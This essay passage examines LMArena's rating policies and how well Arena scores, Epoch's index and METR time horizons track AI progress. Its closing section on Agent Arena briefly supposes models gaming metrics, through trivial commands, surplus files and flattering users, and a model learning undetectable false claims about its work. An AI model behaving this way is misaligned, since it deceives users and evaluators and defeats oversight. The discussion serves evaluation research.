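When it launched the service, LMArena promised to evaluate every model by the same method, without preferential treatment, and to keep the leaderboard free for everyone. It would rate publicly released models "regardless of any commercial interest", and it offered flexible pricing to nonprofits and makers of open-weight models. It also promised to reserve a "sizable portion" of its sampling for public and open-source models. The 2026 policy makes this specific by requiring every battle to include at least one public model and at least 20% of battles to be between two public models. Public models therefore fill at least 60% of the places in battles, and unreleased models at most 40%.

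Outside researchers can look for errors in how the Arena turns votes into scores, because it has published its ranking code and releases a fraction of its battles. But the released battles leave out private variants, so nobody outside the company can see whether paying customers test more of them than others do.

The promise of equal treatment rules out selling a customer extra points, but it doesn't stop a rich provider from paying for thirty rounds of neutral testing, learning from each what voters like, and releasing the version that did best.

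## Can preference rankings be used to track and forecast AI progress?

Arena scores are attractive to forecasters because they are public, have no maximum, and cover nearly every important model, including those whose makers disclose little else. In early 2025 they predicted results on other tests fairly well. By late 2026 the leading models' scores were so close that the ranking did not reflect large advances.

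### Forecasting from Arena scores

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six ways to forecast how well the best language models will do on a benchmark. Two of them predict the benchmark score directly, one from a model's release date and the other from its training compute (the amount of computation used to train it). The other four first predict a measure of general capability, then use it to predict the benchmark score. That measure is either the Arena score or PC-1, a weighted combination of benchmark results that captures as much of the difference between models as one number can.

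A two-step forecast uses a straight line to predict the capability measure from the input, then an S-shaped curve to predict the benchmark score from the capability measure. The team tested all six methods on 38 models and six benchmarks. They sorted the models by release date into four groups and predicted each group after the first by fitting each method to all the earlier groups. The table gives the typical error (root mean square), in percentage points, for the best models of their time.

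| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through the Arena score | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Of the six forecasting routes, the one from release date through the Arena score came second. The one from training compute through the Arena score came last, even though Arena scores rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute. That close fit to past models didn't carry over to new ones. Few models were at the frontier, so small differences in the table mean little.

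Pimpale and colleagues used the second-best route for their real forecasts because almost every frontier model had an Arena score, while many lacked other data. They predicted that in January 2026 models would solve 54% of SWE-bench Verified, a bug-fixing benchmark, with a simple setup and 87% with the best available one. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which joined the Arena in early February, averaged 80.8% over 25 trials. This is about six points below the higher forecast, a smaller miss than the typical error in the table. The result doesn't test the lower forecast, because Opus 4.6 ran at its strongest settings.

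Flaws in the benchmark may explain part of the miss. The S-shaped curve assumed that a perfect score was possible, but OpenAI's audit found serious flaws in 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems. If correct solutions to those 82 always failed, the highest score a model could legitimately get would be about 84%.

### A scale without a unit

Pimpale and colleagues explain that an Arena forecast predicts how good a model would be if it had a certain score relative to today's models. Adding 100 points to every model's score would not change the predicted win rates, so the Arena fixes the scale by giving one model a set score. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, identify this anchor as Mixtral 8x7B, an early open-weight model, at 1,114. The anchor does not establish how much capability a point represents. A new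 model that scores 50 points more than its predecessor should win 57% of battles between them, but that win rate does not show how many more tasks it can do.

The rating gap between two models also shrinks when voters can't tell their answers apart. Suppose two models seem equally good on 90% of questions, and the stronger one wins every battle on the other 10%, which are harder. It wins 55% of battles overall, which gives it a lead of 35 points. The lead would be the same whether the weaker model's answers to the harder questions were slightly worse or useless, and it would disappear if voters stopped asking those questions.

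Ordinary chat contains few questions that only the best models can answer. In November 2026, Granite 4.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, scored 222 points below the leader. By the Arena's formula, it would still win about 22% of its battles against the leader, counting ties as half a win.

Changes in how the Arena collects votes can also look like progress. In May 2026, it began counting votes from ordinary chats turned into battles. These have longer, harder prompts and involve more programming, so a model that is good at such work can gain points without changing.

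These new votes also include no ties, because the Arena discards a battle if the visitor skips the vote. In its older data, a tie counts as half a win for each side, which brings scores closer together. A model that wins 45 battles out of 100, loses 35 and ties 20 has a lead of 35 points. If the visitors who chose a tie skip the vote instead, the lead becomes 44 points, even though their preferences are the same. Arena expected scores to shift only slightly, but it added the votes from March to May gradually over the following month, so the shift would be hard to separate from real improvement.

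### The standings in November 2026

On the text leaderboard that Arena (2026) published on 22 November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first with 1527 points, and the tenth model had 1501. With a 26-point lead, the first model would win about 54% of battles against the tenth.

Anthropic's models held every place from fifth to tenth, with scores within six points of each other. The oldest of the six, Claude Opus 4.6, had been on the Arena since February and scored 1503. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, scored 1502. A forecaster with only these scores would conclude that Anthropic had made almost no progress in nine months.

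Results on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test in which models must figure out how unfamiliar interactive environments work, look very different. When the test launched in March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation reported that humans could solve every environment and that frontier models scored under 1%. In November, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%.

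The rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores may overstate general improvement, since providers had eight months to work on that kind of problem. But a model that can solve most of a test when the best models in March could solve almost none of it has gained some ability, and Arena voters didn't reward that gain.

Looking only at technical questions doesn't solve this. Arena (2026) also publishes a ranking for software questions, which uses about a third of the votes. Its top ten were even closer together, within 18 points. Opus 4.6 was seventh, GPT-6 Astra was fifteenth, and Fable 5.2 was not in the top fifteen.

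A prompt's difficulty seems to matter more than its subject in separating models. Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 were almost level in the Arena's general ranking but clearly separated on its expert prompts. Many software questions are easy enough for all the leading models, so their scores in a ranking based on such questions can stay close even when the models differ greatly on long or difficult programming tasks.

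### When two votes decide first place

When scores are this close, very few votes can determine the order. Huang and colleagues looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would put a different model first. Trying every possible set of votes would take far too long, so they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models with close scores. They then removed the votes that most helped the leader stay ahead, recalculated all the scores exactly, and checked whether the order had changed. This method can miss some reversals, but the ones it finds are real because the final scores are exact.

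In a historical set of 57,477 Arena votes, removing just two (0.003% of the data) was enough to swap the first- and second-placed models, both versions of GPT-4 Turbo. In each removed vote, the second-placed version had lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd or 45th. Such an upset has a large effect because the Bradley-Terry model assigns it a very low probability, so the scores must move further to fit it.

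This is not evidence that anyone manipulated the ranking. Both votes could be honest, since a weak model sometimes gives the answer a visitor prefers. The researchers chose these two votes with hindsight, as the worst case, and removing two at random would almost never change the leader. When they ran the same check on American professional basketball, removing 17 of 109,892 games changed the top team, which is no reason to suspect that someone fixed those games. In both cases the leader was only narrowly ahead.

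MT-bench, a set of 80 carefully designed questions with expert judges, was much more stable. Changing its top model required removing 92 of its 3,355 votes, or 2.7%. Huang and colleagues think this is likely due to the better questions and judges. But their MT-bench data covered only six models, and wider gaps between those models could also explain its stability.

Forecasters are therefore much safer predicting whether some model will beat today's leader by 100 points than predicting which company will be first on a particular day. A few odd votes may decide who is first, but they couldn't produce a 100-point gap.

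### Other measures have gaps too

In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) set out to forecast AI milestones but found that the public data couldn't support it. Costa wanted to relate models' training compute to their "time horizon", which the research organisation METR measures as the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Only seven of the 62 systems Costa selected had both figures. Most of the closed models lacked compute estimates, and none of the open-weight models had a time horizon.

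METR supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the audit, so a flaw in its method would affect almost three-quarters of the evidence. METR had also revised its test. For the seven systems measured on both versions, a doubling of the time horizon on the old version corresponded to an increase of about 2.3 times on the new one, with a plausible range of 2.0 to 2.6. Joining the two series directly would make progress appear to speed up at the point where the test changed. Costa chose his systems for their relevance, so these percentages don't describe AI evaluation as a whole.

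*Frontier Lag* shows how much a result can depend on the choice of scale. Gringras and Salahshoor measured how far the language models tested in 18,574 academic papers were behind the best available at the time. Their main scale was the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. They repeated the analysis with Arena scores and with the intelligence index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently.

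| Median gap in the papers | Epoch's index | Arena score | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behind the best model available | 10.5 | 94 | 5 |
| Behind a stronger model of the same family | 12.6 | 112 | 0 |

On all three scales, the first row shows that the typical paper tests an outdated model, and the gap grows from year to year. The second row covers only papers that tested a model when a stronger one from the same family was available and the two had been released within 90 days of each other. The gap in this row is 112 points on Arena's scale, which means the stronger model would win about 66% of battles, but the typical gap on Artificial Analysis's scale is zero.

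Neither figure in that row is very reliable. On Epoch's scale, 2,588 of the 4,014 papers compare the same two models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, so the median is the gap between those two. The study's dates put the models exactly 90 days apart. OpenAI's own release date for GPT-4 puts them one day outside the limit, and using it lowers the median from 12.6 to 8.5. The zero could be a real tie, or it could result from a scale that is too coarse or from two models sharing one entry. The study does not establish which.

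### Joining many benchmarks

Epoch's index uses item-response theory, a method from educational testing, to estimate each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together. This is much like how the Bradley-Terry model estimates the strengths of two opponents, except that one opponent is a benchmark. Models don't all need scores on the same benchmarks, and once the best models have nearly perfect scores on one, a harder one can still separate them.

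This scale is relative too. Epoch fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and warns that a value means nothing on its own. But unlike in the Arena, hard problems count even if visitors to a chat site rarely ask about them.

Over the long run the two scales agree well. Gringras and Salahshoor found a correlation of 0.93 among the 53 models that had both scores in April 2026. But those models range from weak to strong, so the correlation could be high even if the scales disagree seriously about the best few.

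That disagreement was clear by autumn 2026. In Epoch AI's *Models*, an OpenAI model released on 3 September ranked first with a score of 166, and an Anthropic model released on 1 September ranked second with 164. The dates match GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which the Arena listed within two days of release. Opus 4.6 was not in Epoch's top ten, so it scored at most 158, at least six points behind Fable 5.1. Six points is about half the average step between major model generations. On the Arena in November, however, Opus 4.6 was one point ahead of Fable 5.1, and GPT-6 Astra was not in the top fifteen.

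The index can also show how long each model keeps the lead. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 led for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

Providers could still game the index by training for the benchmarks it includes, as Epoch acknowledges. To limit this, Epoch runs some tests itself and takes others from independent leaderboards. Another, less obvious weakness is that the index uses each model's best score on a benchmark across different settings, such as how long the model may think. This is best-of-N selection again, so a model tested in twenty configurations has more chances of a lucky result than one tested in two. The benefit is smaller than on the Arena, because one lucky result affects only one of many benchmarks.

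### Counting what agents do

The Arena's own alternative, Agent Arena, measures behaviour during real work. Its longer tasks should make it easier to tell strong and weak models apart, but counting what users do also gives providers new measures to optimise for. A model could produce more files than the task needs to get more downloads, or flatter users so that fewer complain.

One of its measures shows how hard it is to choose what to count. Agents often work by running commands in Bash, a command-line program. The Arena originally scored how quickly a model recovered after a failed command. Like the first steerability measure, this gave no credit to a model that made no mistakes. It also counted any later command that worked as a recovery, even if it was unrelated to the failure. On 12 October 2026, Arena changed the measure to failures per command, with a language model deciding what counts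 as a failure. This is fairer, but a provider could lower its failure rate by training a model to run many trivial commands that almost never fail.

Many models moved up or down after the change. The Arena promised to publish older scores recalculated with the new method, which forecasters will need for a trend that runs through October.

On 8 October the Arena also introduced the Alignment Index, which uses real agent sessions to measure failures such as unauthorised actions, false attribution and pretending to have finished a task. The index measures reliability, so a rising score wouldn't show that models can do more. A model could improve its score by attempting less or by asking permission at every step, though checking how much work it completes would reveal that. A model that had learned to make false claims the Arena couldn't detect would be much harder to notice, because its score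 would improve while its behaviour got worse.
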